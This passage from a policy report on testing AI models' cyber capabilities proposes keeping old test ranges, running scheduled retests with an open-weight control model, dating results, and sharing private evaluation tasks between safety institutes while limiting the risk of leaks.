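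AISI could use Zero Energy in the same way. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027. If AISI runs each leading open-weight model on the current version of the range, the first success will give defenders a clear sign that open-weight models have reached that level. AISI should therefore keep this version, including its faulty router, after it builds the next one.

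### Retests, dates and shared tasks

Testers could repeat their measurements on a schedule, such as every three months, to catch changes that a developer has not announced. AISI's retest of Mythos Preview shows the value of repeating a test, but the institute ran it because it had received a newer checkpoint. If each measurement used only a few runs, repeating it would catch only large changes.

A scheduled retest should include an open-weight model as a control. Its parameters cannot change, so if its score on an offline range changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test must have changed. Ten full runs on one of AISI's ranges would cost about $460 at the price AISI reported for GLM-5.2. This control cannot show whether newer models have seen the answers in training, because the control model's training ended before the answers appeared.

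Putting a date on every result takes almost no effort. The date of the test matters as much as the date of publication. RAND, for example, published its trial with human participants nine months after the models it used were released. Irregular already requires a timestamp with each FrontierCyber result. Dates make old results easier to recognise, but evaluators still have to run new tests to replace them.

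Institutes could also share private tasks, which would spread the cost of building them and let several teams check the same result. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, using The Last Ones among other tests. ITPro reports that Burnham is opening up AISI's expertise to other countries, which could lead to more joint assessments.

Sharing tasks makes leaks more likely because more people hold them. If each of five institutes had an independent 5% chance of leaking the tasks in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%. Sharing also spreads mistakes, as happened when several of Irregular's customers used the same faulty scenario.

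Each institute could limit the damage from a leak by keeping some comparable tasks to itself. If earlier models had done equally well on the shared and unshared tasks but a new model did much better on the shared ones, the institutes would have good reason to suspect a leak and replace the shared tasks.
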